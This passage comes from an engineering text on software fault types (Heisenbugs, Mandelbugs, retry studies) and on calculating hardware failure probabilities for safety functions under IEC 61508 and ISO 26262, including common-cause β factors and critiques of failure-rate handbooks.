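4. Task 1 resumes with the old value of 0, adds one and also writes 1.

The count is now 1 although two sensors have read high, so the valve stays open. If the interrupt had come slightly later, the count would have reached 2. If the gap between reading and writing lasts one microsecond and an interrupt comes at a random point in every millisecond, the interrupt falls in the gap about once in 1,000 such demands. A programmer who repeats the test will almost certainly see the software work.

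Even so, the program is deterministic. An interrupt at the same instruction would produce the same failure. The timing is effectively another input. The formula for the pfd still applies if x includes the timing, though nobody could write out a full profile of such inputs.

Researchers later adopted the broader term Mandelbug, after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, for faults whose failures appear chaotic. The failures may appear this way because they depend on timing or on the rest of the system, or because a long delay separates the first error from the visible failure. Aging-related bugs are Mandelbugs whose errors build up while the program runs. The software doesn't wear out, but its internal state degrades, for example when it keeps reserving memory without releasing it.

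In 1991, a rounding error in a Patriot missile battery grew with running time until the system failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, judged that a reboot would have cleared the error. A constant failure rate λ doesn't fit this kind of fault, because the risk depends on the time since the last restart.

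### How common such faults are

Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which built fault-tolerant machines. Tandem used process pairs, in which a backup process on another processor takes over when the primary one fails. The pairs worked against software faults even though both processes ran the same program. Gray conjectured that this was because reviews, tests and months of use had already removed most of the bugs that recur on every retry.

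Gray tested the idea only on the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, using error logs from several dozen systems. He counted a fault as a Bohrbug if the backup also failed when it retried the operation, and as a Heisenbug otherwise. Of 132 software faults, one was a Bohrbug and 131 were Heisenbugs. He described this as the only experiment he had done.

Lee and Iyer (1995) examined Tandem's operating system in more detail in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*. They started with 200 problem reports from about four months of 1991, each describing a processor failure that looked like a software problem. After they removed those with other causes and a few they could not classify, 169 software failures remained. In 138 of them, or 82%, only one processor stopped and the system kept running.

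This supports Gray less strongly than it seems to, because only 40 of the 138 cases were survived by the backup repeating the failed task without triggering the fault. In one example, a process requested a block of memory while its processor was busy and none was free. A faulty routine reported success anyway, so the process used a meaningless address and crashed. Lee and Iyer's best guess is that the backup repeated the request on a less busy processor, where memory was available.

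In another 28 cases the backup never had to repeat the task, and in 22 the failure had originally occurred in the backup. In 17 cases the backup failed from the same fault as the primary. So of the 57 failures where the records show what happened when the backup ran the same task, 40 (70%) did not recur. Those 40 are only 24% of all 169 failures.

In 2000, researchers studying bug reports for three open-source programs got a much lower figure. They selected 139 serious bugs in released versions of the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, and judged from the reports and the code whether a retry would have worked. They classed 113 bugs, or 81%, as independent of anything outside the program. Another 14 depended on a condition likely to persist, such as a full disk. Only 12, or 9%, depended on a temporary condition, such as timing.

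Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, sorted the faults from 18 missions run by NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory into the same families of bugs. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, used the circumstances that exposed each defect to estimate that roughly 20–40% of the defects in a software product were Mandelbugs. He called this very comparable to the result for the space missions.

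| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | Faults logged by one program | 131 of 132 vanished on retry |
| Lee and Iyer | Reported failures of an operating system | 138 of 169 stopped only one processor; 40 of 169 vanished on retry |
| Open-source programs, 2000 | Distinct serious bugs | 12 of 139 likely to vanish on retry |
| Chillarege | Defects in one product | About 20–40% Mandelbugs |

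Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. An error log records a fault every time it causes trouble, so one frequent Heisenbug could account for most of the entries. The open-source study counted each bug once, however often it occurred. It also relied on people to file reports, and they may not report a crash they cannot repeat. Gray's logs recorded such crashes automatically.

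The percentages also depend on how each study defines its bugs. A memory leak in Apache made one block of memory grow past 100 megabytes in less than five hours. The open-source study classed this bug as independent of the environment, and a backup that inherits all of the program's memory would also inherit the leak. A researcher looking for aging-related bugs would probably count the leak as aging-related. Chillarege's percentage measures something broader than the others, because a Mandelbug need not vanish on retry.

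Some of the difference may be real, since Tandem probably tested its operating system harder than volunteers tested a desktop. But the later data offer little support for Gray's idea that Heisenbugs come to dominate as software matures. The proportions in Apache and MySQL stayed about the same from release to release, and in Chillarege's product the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall with age.

The Tandem results qualify the rule that a second copy gives no protection against design faults. A second copy can help against a Heisenbug if its timing and memory contents differ from the first's. Gray pointed out that two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep lose this advantage, because they fail together.

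Prokop's more recent study suggests that retrying is a weak defence in aerospace. It covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all from spacecraft, aircraft, launch vehicles and missiles. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output rather than stopping. Prokop found rebooting ineffective against wrong output and unreliable even when the software had stopped producing output. The sample consists of losses and close calls serious enough to be recorded, so it leaves out the many crashes that a restart fixed. Whether a reboot would have helped was also a matter of judgement. But these incidents are closer than a stalled print queue to the failures that a safety function has to prevent.

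### Common faults and rare ones

Faults in the same program can also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Gray cites a 1984 paper by Edward Adams of IBM, who found that most bugs are very unlikely to turn up a second time. Lee and Iyer's data seem to contradict this at first. They traced 153 of their reports to 100 distinct faults, and 110 of the 153 (72%) described a fault that someone had already reported.

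Both findings can be true if a few faults are common and the rest are extremely rare. A fault that stops machines at one site after another must have a failure rate orders of magnitude higher than one that a single customer meets once. *Measurement of failure rate in widely distributed software* (1995) uses the term "fault weight" for a single fault's effect on the overall failure rate. It corresponds to the probability, under the operational profile, that an input falls in that fault's failure region.

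Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure once a year and 99 faults that each cause one every 10,000 years. Fixing all 99 rare faults lowers the overall failure rate by about 1%, while fixing the common one lowers it by about 99%. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so a Tandem study that Gray describes recommended installing a software fix early only if the bug was causing outages. Adams had reached similar conclusions.

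The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate, which makes it hard to forecast reliability from the faults already found. Gray guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code still contained one bug per thousand lines, or about 4,000 bugs. Yet software caused an outage only about once in 50 years of operation per system. On average, each bug therefore caused an outage about once in 200,000 years, although process pairs kept many failures from becoming outages.

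## Calculating whether hardware meets its failure-rate target

IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate the probability of dangerous random hardware failures. For the vessel's shutdown, the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) must be at most 5 × 10⁻³ for the sensor, logic unit and valve combined. The engineer identifies each part's harmful failures, converts their rate into a probability, adds the probabilities for the three parts and compares the total with the target.

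### Sorting the failures

Safe failures, such as a sensor reading too high and stopping production, don't count against the target. The engineer divides dangerous failures into those the equipment detects itself and those it doesn't. A modern pressure transmitter checks its own electronics, and if it finds a fault, an alarm can bring a technician within hours. A dangerous failure that these checks miss stays hidden until the next proof test, when a technician checks that the safety function still works, or until the pressure rises and the function fails to respond.

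To find the split, an analyst goes through the device component by component and lists how each one can fail, how often, and whether the self-checks would catch it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry group, gives these rates for a pressure transmitter:

| Kind of failure | Symbol | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | λS | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dangerous, detected | λDD | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
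| Dangerous, undetected | λDU | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the self-checks detect, here 8/(8 + 5) = 62%. Proof tests do not count towards it.

### One sensor

Suppose the sensor has just passed a proof test. With λ as the dangerous undetected rate, the probability that it has failed unnoticed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero to λτ, where τ is the time between proof tests, and then drops back to zero. Its average is half the peak:

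PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

With yearly tests, τ is 8,760 hours and the result is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 = 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that PFDavg is also the average fraction of time the function is down, which for this sensor is 19 hours a year. That figure averages over rare, long outages. The sensor works for about 230 years on average before it fails, and the failure then goes unnoticed for about six months.

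Detected failures add λDD times the repair time. If repairs take eight hours, this adds 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is small enough to ignore. But *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reports several cases at Norwegian oil and gas facilities where nobody corrected a detected failure for several weeks. A three-week delay would add 4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly a fifth of the main term, unless the plant stopped production in the meantime.

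The formula also takes for granted that the proof test finds everything. The 61508 Association gives the example of a valve test that includes closing the valve but not checking it for internal leaks. Such leaks account for 15% of that valve type's failures, so the test covers only 85%. The rest stay hidden until somebody restores the valve to as-new condition. If the test of the vessel's sensor finds 90% of hidden failures, and the plant replaces the sensor every ten years, then

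PFDavg ≈ λ(0.9 × 1 year/2 + 0.1 × 10 years/2) = 4.2 × 10⁻³.

Missing one failure in ten almost doubles the result.

### Adding up the chain

The shutdown fails if any one of its three parts fails, so the engineer adds their PFDavg values. (Strictly, the sum counts double failures twice, but they are too rare to matter.) Take the valve at the lower of its two disputed rates from the earlier example, a sensor with a perfect proof test, and a logic unit with the rates that the Association lists for input, processor and output modules:

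| Part | PFDavg |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Logic unit | 0.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Valve | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Total | 5.8 × 10⁻³ |

The total is inside the SIL 2 band but exceeds the vessel's limit of 5 × 10⁻³, so the design fails. A sensor with a lower failure probability could have met the limit with the same valve. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, stress that the engineer has to compare the result with the risk reduction the function needs, not with the edge of the band.

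The logic unit contributes very little to the total. In the Association's worked example, a shutdown with three transmitters and two valves, the valves account for 81% of the total and the logic unit for less than 0.2%, so spending money on a better logic unit would barely reduce it.

### A second sensor

The plant could fit a second sensor, with either one able to trigger the shutdown. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* shows that this probability averages (λτ)²/3 over the test interval τ, which gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the vessel. Squaring the single-sensor average of 2.2 × 10⁻³ would give 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low because the probability of having failed peaks for both sensors at the same time, just before the yearly test.

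A result of 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ is better than anyone may claim even at SIL 4, and it depends entirely on the sensors being independent. They may sit on the same pipe, come from the same factory and rely on the same technician for calibration. The usual way to include common-cause failures is the β-factor model, in which a fraction β of failures hits every channel at once and the rest are independent:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

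The last term has the same form as the formula for one sensor because two sensors protect against common-cause failures no better than one does. With β = 5%, the independent part is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the common-cause part is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and common-cause failures account for about 95% of it.

The second sensor improves the result 19-fold, compared with about 340-fold if the sensors failed independently. However reliable the sensors are, the improvement can't exceed 1/β, or 20-fold here. The 19-fold improvement is still enough for the vessel, since the chain now adds up to 3.7 × 10⁻³.

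In the plain model, a third sensor would hardly help, because a common cause disables all three. IEC 61508 adjusts β for larger groups. When two of three sensors have to agree, the Association multiplies β by 1.5.

### Where β comes from

Although 95% of the result depends on β, IEC 61508 estimates β with a checklist rather than from measurements. The checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, differences in technology, maintenance procedures, staff training and control of the environment. Each answer earns points, and a table converts the total into a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, or between 0.5% and 5% for logic units. Hauge and colleagues consider the checklist too coarse. Several answers usually have to improve before β moves to the next value in the table, so separating the sensors better may not change it.

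They went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, together with people who worked there, and suggested much higher values than those in the 2013 edition of the PDS data handbook:

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Old β | Suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |
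| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |

At 15%, the vessel's pair of sensors has a PFDavg of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times worse than at 5%.

The new values are uncertain too. Among level transmitters, the study found 54 dangerous undetected failures, of which 13 happened in three common-cause events, one involving nine transmitters and the others two each. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as a double failure gives 13%, and a third method, which requires guessing how many transmitters belong to a group, gives 18%. The study also counted simultaneous failures of equipment in different safety functions, which probably makes some estimates too high for a pair in the same function. But the earlier values came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, and even the lowest of the three estimates is twice the old figure for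 transmitters.

### Systematic causes in a random calculation

A common-cause failure needs a root cause and something that couples the channels. For example, the root cause might be a calibration mistake, and the coupling might be that the same technician calibrates every transmitter on the vessel. IEC 61508 classes that mistake as systematic, so it should be excluded from a calculation of random hardware failures, but the common-cause factor β includes it. Hauge and colleagues write that any failure with the potential to become a common-cause failure has the properties of a systematic one. If they are right, most of the "random" failure figure for the pair of sensors comes from systematic causes.

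If the plant buys sensors with half the failure rate, βλτ/2 also halves, even though the technician makes as many mistakes as before.

Mixing sources can also hide failures. Suppose that 3 of the 20 valve failures in the earlier example had belonged to common-cause events, so that β is 15%. At the full rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, common causes account for 3 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst who strikes out the 12 systematic failures and keeps β at 15% gets 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, less than half of what happened. A β from field records belongs with a failure rate that counts the same events. (Two channels that run the same program also share its faults, which nuclear analysts model separately.)

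### Functions that act continuously

A function in constant use has to meet a PFH target instead. One sensor has a PFH equal to λ, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided that the machine stops safely whenever the self-checks find a fault. For a pair, the probability that both have failed independently by the end of a test interval is ((1 − β)λτ)². Dividing by τ gives an average frequency, and common causes add βλ:

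PFH ≈ ((1 − β)λ)²τ + βλ.

With yearly tests and β = 5%, the pair's dangerous failure rate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ + 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This moves the pair from the SIL 2 band to SIL 3, and common causes again account for over 90% of the total.

### Limits on the architecture

To claim a SIL under IEC 61508, hardware must meet its PFDavg or PFH target and satisfy architectural constraints, which require a minimum amount of redundancy regardless of the calculated result. Under the main method, Route 1H, this minimum depends on three properties.

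Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is the number of dangerous faults a group of devices can have and still do its job. It is 0 for one sensor and 1 for a pair in which either sensor can act alone. Analog Devices' *The advantages of hardware fault tolerance* notes that good diagnostics do not raise the HFT.

The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

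SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU).

For the vessel's sensor it is 13/18, or 72%.

Lastly, a device is type A if engineers know all its failure modes, can fully predict its behavior under faults and have dependable failure data for it. Otherwise it is type B. Valves are usually type A, and sensors with built-in software are often type B. The table gives the highest SIL that a group of identical devices may claim:

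| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type A, HFT 1 | Type A, HFT 2 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 | Type B, HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

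If the vessel's sensor is type B, a single sensor is limited to SIL 1, although its PFDavg is in the SIL 2 band. The plant would therefore need the second sensor even if the sum had met the target. The pair is limited to SIL 2, although its PFDavg is low enough for SIL 3. The permitted SIL is always the lower of the PFDavg result and the architectural limit.

### Why the number alone was not enough

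In *Architectural Constraints* (2006), Lundteigen and Rausand write that the constraints are meant to stop people from using an over-optimistic PFD or PFH to justify too simple a design. They argue that the calculated figure may be wrong because it covers only random hardware failures and usually leaves out software, because the analyst may have missed a failure mode, and because the failure rates are themselves uncertain. They compare the constraints to a precautionary principle, under which a designer adds protection when there is too little evidence of safety.

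But the SFF is calculated from the same uncertain failure rates, and it also rises with the rate of safe failures. Suppose a manufacturer adds non-essential circuits to the vessel's sensor that raise its safe failure rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 37 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The SFF rises from 72% to 90%, and the manufacturer may now claim SIL 2 for a single sensor, even though its dangerous failure rate hasn't changed. Lundteigen and Rausand proposed counting only detected dangerous failures in the numerator. Under that measure, adding the circuits would lower the sensor's score from 44% to 16%.

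The 2010 edition of the standard addressed part of the problem. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, it emphasized that only failures that force a safe state, such as a false shutdown, count as "safe". Circuits that play no part in the safety function no longer improve a device's score, but a device that often shuts the plant down for no reason still scores well.

The thresholds affect cost because a plant needs two Type A valves to reach SIL 3 if their SFF is at least 60%, and three if it is lower. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, says designers and manufacturers have always tried to prove 60% to avoid needing a third valve. One valve in the 61508 Association's data has an SFF of 60.5%. If its safe failure rate were 5% lower, its SFF would be 59.5%, and the plant would need three valves even though each one failed slightly less often.

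The 2010 edition also added Route 2H, which drops the SFF and sets minimum redundancy directly. Manufacturers using it need extensive field data and must state the failure rate with 90% confidence. This seems a better way to address doubts about the failure rate, since it requires better evidence. Lundteigen and Rausand question where the Route 1H table came from and whether it creates false confidence, but they still find the constraints useful as a record of good practice.

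### The targets for cars

ISO 26262 does not use the SFF. It sets two percentages and a rate for each hazard the car's designers have to prevent, such as braking when nobody asked for it. The single-point fault metric covers faults that can cause the hazard on their own, either because no safety mechanism guards against them or because the mechanism misses them (residual faults):

single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ single-point + λ residual) / λ total.

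The latent-fault metric covers faults that do nothing by themselves but leave the car exposed to the next one. A dead monitoring circuit is an example, if neither the car nor the driver notices it. The metric is

1 − λ latent / (λ total − λ single-point − λ residual).

For ASIL D, the single-point fault metric must be at least 99% and the latent-fault metric at least 90%. The overall rate of hardware failures that cause the hazard must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

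Suppose the relevant hardware in a brake controller has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, including 5 FIT of single-point and residual faults and 60 FIT of latent ones. The metrics are 99.5% and 1 − 60/995 = 94%. The 5 FIT count directly towards the rate. Double failures add a little more. If all 60 FIT are dead monitors, and those monitors guard against 900 FIT of other faults, then over a life of 10,000 operating hours the average is

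900 × 10⁻⁹ × 60 × 10⁻⁹ × 10,000/2 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or about 0.3 FIT. The controller passes all three tests.

A controller five times as large with the same percentages would have 25 FIT of single-point and residual faults and would miss the failure-rate target. A very simple controller with a total of 100 FIT, 5 of them single-point, could meet the target but would score only 95% on the single-point fault metric, so its designers would have to add a safety mechanism even though the hardware rarely fails. The percentages therefore serve the same purpose as the architectural constraints in IEC 61508. They also have the same weakness, because safe faults in the relevant hardware raise the single-point fault metric just as they raise the SFF.

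## Choosing the failure rates that go into the calculation

The formulas for PFDavg and PFH start from a failure rate λ. If an engineer enters half the true rate for the vessel's valve, the valve looks twice as reliable as it is, and no later step reveals the mistake. The rate can come from a prediction handbook, a manufacturer's life test, an industry database of field failures or the plant's own maintenance records.

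*Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources of failure rates that satellite builders can use, with experience in orbit first, life tests on the ground second and handbooks third. Engineers often have to start with a handbook anyway. *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380* (Rajaram) points out that a new chip has no field record, and that many chipmakers never get all the failed parts back from customers.

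### Handbooks and databases in use

| Source | Main field | Latest edition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-217F | US military electronics | Notice 2, 1995 | In use, with no update since |
| Telcordia SR-332 | Telecommunications | Issue 4, 2016 | Active |
| Siemens SN 29500 | Industrial electronics | 2010 for integrated circuits | Active |
| FIDES | French aerospace and defence | 2022 Edition A | Active |
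| IEC TR 62380 | Cars | 2004 | Replaced by IEC 61709, but its model survives in ISO 26262-11 (2018) |
| PDS data handbook | Norwegian oil industry | 2021 | Active |

Sources disagree about whether SN 29500 is still active. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, list it as cancelled, while *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* lists a 2013 edition as active. Chipmakers were publishing failure rates from it in 2025, so it is still in use.

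The first five sources in the table cover electronics and are little help with the vessel's valve. For that, the engineer would turn to the PDS data or to OREDA, in which oil companies pool failure records from their offshore and onshore equipment. exida also publishes rates for process equipment. Field databases reflect actual weather, maintenance and mistakes, but they average over many sites and models. Their rates also depend on how the failures were sorted into random and systematic.

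### How a handbook model works

In the 1965 edition of MIL-HDBK-217, every integrated circuit on a single chip had the same failure rate, 0.4 per million hours. Later editions start from a base rate for each type of part and multiply it by adjustment factors, written π. Most other handbooks use some version of this method. For a resistor, MIL-HDBK-217F gives

λ = λb × πT × πP × πS × πQ × πE.

SQC Online, a website for reliability calculations, reproduces the tables of values. Suppose a circuit board in the vessel's control room contains an ordinary film resistor:

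| Term | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λb, base rate | Film resistor | 0.0037 per million hours |
| πT, temperature | 40 °C | 1.16 |
| πP, power | 0.13 watts | 0.451 |
| πS, stress | Half its rated power | 1.231 |
| πQ, quality | Commercial part | 10 |
| πE, environment | Fixed equipment on the ground | 4 |

The product is 0.095 failures per million hours, or 95 FIT.

The factors have very unequal effects. Heating the resistor from 40 °C to 70 °C raises the rate by 29%. Replacing the commercial part with one that has the military reliability grade R lowers it a hundredfold, although the circuit is the same. An engineer can therefore lower the calculated rate far more by buying a higher-grade part than by cooling the resistor.

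Peter and colleagues explain that the handbook's compilers derived such factors by fitting a regression formula to records of field failures. Because records were scarce, the compilers kept incomplete ones and treated missing information as a separate category. Predictions from a formula fitted this way can be badly wrong outside the range of the data. When somebody extended the model for a 4-kilobit memory chip to a 64-kilobit one, the predicted time between failures was 13 seconds.

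This detailed calculation is called the parts stress method. Early in a project, before anyone knows the temperatures and loads, engineers use the simpler parts count method, which needs only the number of parts, their quality and the environment. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, the parts count method usually gives a higher failure rate than the parts stress method.

### One chip, two handbooks

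Texas Instruments' *TPS6289xx-Q1 Functional Safety FIT Rate, FMD and Pin FMA* (2025) lists the same automotive voltage converter at 29 FIT under the IEC TR 62380 handbook and 60 FIT under the SN 29500 handbook.

The IEC model adds up separate rates for the silicon die, the package around it and electrical overstress, such as a voltage surge from outside. For this chip, they are 8, 21 and 0 FIT. The zero is the model's default assumption. SN 29500 starts from a reference rate for a chip of that type and size, then multiplies it by factors for voltage, temperature and drift sensitivity:

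λ = λref × πU × πT × πD.

The 60 FIT from SN 29500 is only λref, the failure rate when the inside of the chip is at 70 °C. The 29 FIT applies to a car that runs for 5.8% of the time, about 500 hours a year, in surroundings as hot as 85 °C. The chip also produces 2.5 watts of heat, so its inside would often be above 70 °C in a running car. Converting the 60 FIT to those conditions would probably raise it.

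The two figures also refer to different hours. The IEC model includes the time the car spends parked in its average. Over running hours alone, the same failures give a rate of 29/0.058 = 500 FIT. According to Rajaram, ISO 26262 recommends using an accurate usage profile and a failure rate based on operating time, to prevent parked time from lowering the rate without justification.

Engineers disagree about whether SN 29500 is optimistic or conservative. Rajaram calls it optimistic because its package rate leaves out the solder joints between chip and board. Electronic Design's *Know Your Safety Application Notes (Part 1)* (2025), by an engineer at Analog Devices, calls it conservative because its reference rates come mostly from parts that customers returned, and so include damage from electrical overstress. Both descriptions can be right, because the first is about solder joints and the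 second is about electrical overstress, which the IEC model sets to zero.

MIL-HDBK-217F gives one commercial resistor a higher failure rate than either of the other handbooks gives the entire converter chip. Different conditions explain some of the difference, but few engineers would expect the resistor to fail before the chip.

Rajaram advises engineers to choose one method, use it consistently and state every assumption. Otherwise a supplier can pick whichever handbook flatters each part.

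### The constant-rate assumption

With a constant failure rate, a part that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Handbooks justify this assumption with the bathtub curve, a plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high while manufacturing defects show up, stays low and flat through the useful life, and rises as parts wear out. A handbook rate describes only the flat part. Kosinski and colleagues trace the curve to a 17th-century study of human mortality, which engineers adapted for vacuum tubes in the 1940s and 1950s.

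The assumption of a constant failure rate has some support for electronics. Good manufacturers now screen out most weak parts, and Kosinski and colleagues say wear-out has historically not been a problem, even on 15-year satellite missions. But they warn that newer parts may not last as long, and they leave open whether the assumption holds for modern electronics.

Peter and colleagues think the question was settled long ago. Tests published in 1961 showed failure rates that fell with age, and semiconductor data from 1971 showed a decline lasting many thousands of hours. Defenders of the bathtub curve called this a long period of early failures. The automotive society SAE eventually extended that period to 100,000 hours in its method, so a car that runs for 10,000 hours in its life would never reach the flat part of the curve.

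Mechanical parts cause the opposite problem. The Weibull distribution, a common model of ageing, gives a failure rate at age t of

h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1),

where η sets the typical lifetime and k sets how the rate changes with age. The rate is constant if k = 1 and rises if k is larger. Take a valve seal with k = 3 and η = 20 years. Over the first five years, its failure rate averages 0.003 per year. At age 15 it is 0.084 per year, or 27 times higher. An engineer who measured the rate on young valves and applied it to old ones would be wrong by that factor, however carefully the plant had kept its records.

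Rajaram says that neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 supports calculating the hardware metrics from a changing failure rate, so chipmakers use a constant, pessimistic approximation over the product's life. This is reasonable as long as the approximation really is pessimistic.

### Failures with identifiable causes

A rate fitted to failure records doesn't show why the parts failed. Peter and colleagues give the example of solder joints, which crack when a board repeatedly heats up and cools down. The predictions in MIL-HDBK-217 depend on steady temperature but not on temperature cycles. If an engineer lowers a board's average temperature by switching it off every night, the predicted failure rate falls, but the joints may crack sooner.

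Peter and colleagues prefer physics of failure, in which the engineer identifies each mechanism that could break the part, works out the stresses on it and models the time to failure. This can show a designer what to change, which a handbook rate can't. But it requires detailed knowledge of materials, dimensions and use, and they concede that it is difficult to combine many mechanisms into a prediction for a whole system.

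Many failures of electronic equipment have causes other than a broken part. Peter and colleagues reproduce two surveys from the 1990s in which parts caused 22% and 16% of failures. Design and manufacturing together caused 24% in one survey and 39% in the other, and software, management and similar causes accounted for a further share. IEC 61508 would class most of the failures not caused by parts as systematic.

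### Predicted and demonstrated reliability

The paper by Peter and colleagues is an appendix to the US National Research Council's 2015 study of reliability growth in defense systems. It compares predicted and measured mean time between failures (MTBF), which is 1/λ if the failure rate λ is constant. For 14 products, mostly computer equipment and aircraft electronics, the measured MTBF was between 0.54 and 12.2 times the predicted one. Twelve of the 14 did better than predicted. The highest ratio was for a yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's nose. Its predicted MTBF was 4,600 hours, and its measured MTBF was about 56,000.

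Military systems have failed more often in testing than handbooks predicted, sometimes far more often. In *Reliability Predictions*, Jais, Werner and Das (2013) compared handbook predictions with test results for military programs. Peter and colleagues report that the data came from agencies across the Department of Defense and that the predicted mean time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the time demonstrated in testing. At the highest ratio, a system predicted to average three months between failures would average about ten hours.

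Part of that gap arises because a demonstrated MTBF includes failures from design mistakes and software, which handbook predictions leave out. If parts cause only a fifth of all failures, a perfect prediction for the parts will overstate the system's MTBF fivefold. This could explain the smaller ratios, but it is very unlikely to explain the ratio of 218.

Extra causes of failure cannot explain the yaw damper's result either, because they only shorten the time between failures. If the failure count was complete, the handbook rates for the damper's parts must have been at least 12 times too high. These cases are therefore better evidence against the part rates than the more dramatic military ones.

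The critics are not neutral, since Das co-wrote both papers and his research center at the University of Maryland has long worked on physics of failure. Peter and colleagues also mistakenly write that some office computers lasted three orders of magnitude longer than predicted, when their own table gives ratios of 7.5 and 11.8 for those machines. This mistake doesn't affect their main finding that predictions miss by large factors in both directions.

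### The defense that handbooks are for comparing designs

Defenders of the handbooks reply that nobody should read the predictions as forecasts. One stated purpose of MIL-HDBK-217, quoted by the maintenance publisher Reliabilityweb, is to give a common basis for comparing related or competing designs. Kosinski and colleagues call a prediction a "figure of merit" for choosing between options. The Department of Defense marked the 1995 notice, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, "for guidance only". Peter and colleagues quote a proponent who wrote in 1990 that the handbook "is not intended to predict field reliability".

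A 1987 test of army radios shows how well the comparisons work. Nine vendors supplied predictions, and the army then measured each radio:

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

The predictions for the nine radios differ by less than a factor of four, while the results differ by a factor of 135. The predicted order partly matches the actual order, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have got the second-best one. With only nine radios, though, this correlation could easily be due to chance. Jais and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for their larger set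 of defense systems and concluded that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

Comparisons within one design may work better, since many of the errors are shared. An engineer might reasonably use a handbook to see which parts dominate the failure rate of a board. But for functional safety, the engineer has to show that the vessel's shutdown has a PFDavg below 5 × 10⁻³, and can't do that with failure rates that are only good for ranking designs. If the defenders are right about what the handbooks are for, using them in a SIL calculation is a misuse.

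### Bounding a rate from records

Field records give an absolute rate, but a short record with no failures does not mean that the rate is zero. To get an upper bound with confidence C, the engineer finds the rate λ at which e^(−λT), the probability of no failures in T hours, is only 1 − C:

λ upper = −ln(1 − C) / T.

For 10⁷ hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 70% confidence and 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95%. A device with a true rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would have a 30% chance of completing those hours without a failure.

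When there have been n failures, the bound comes from the chi-squared distribution with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom:

λ upper = χ²(C; 2n + 2) / 2T.

For 10⁷ hours, in units of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this gives:

| Failures | Simple estimate n/T | 70% bound | 90% bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 29 |

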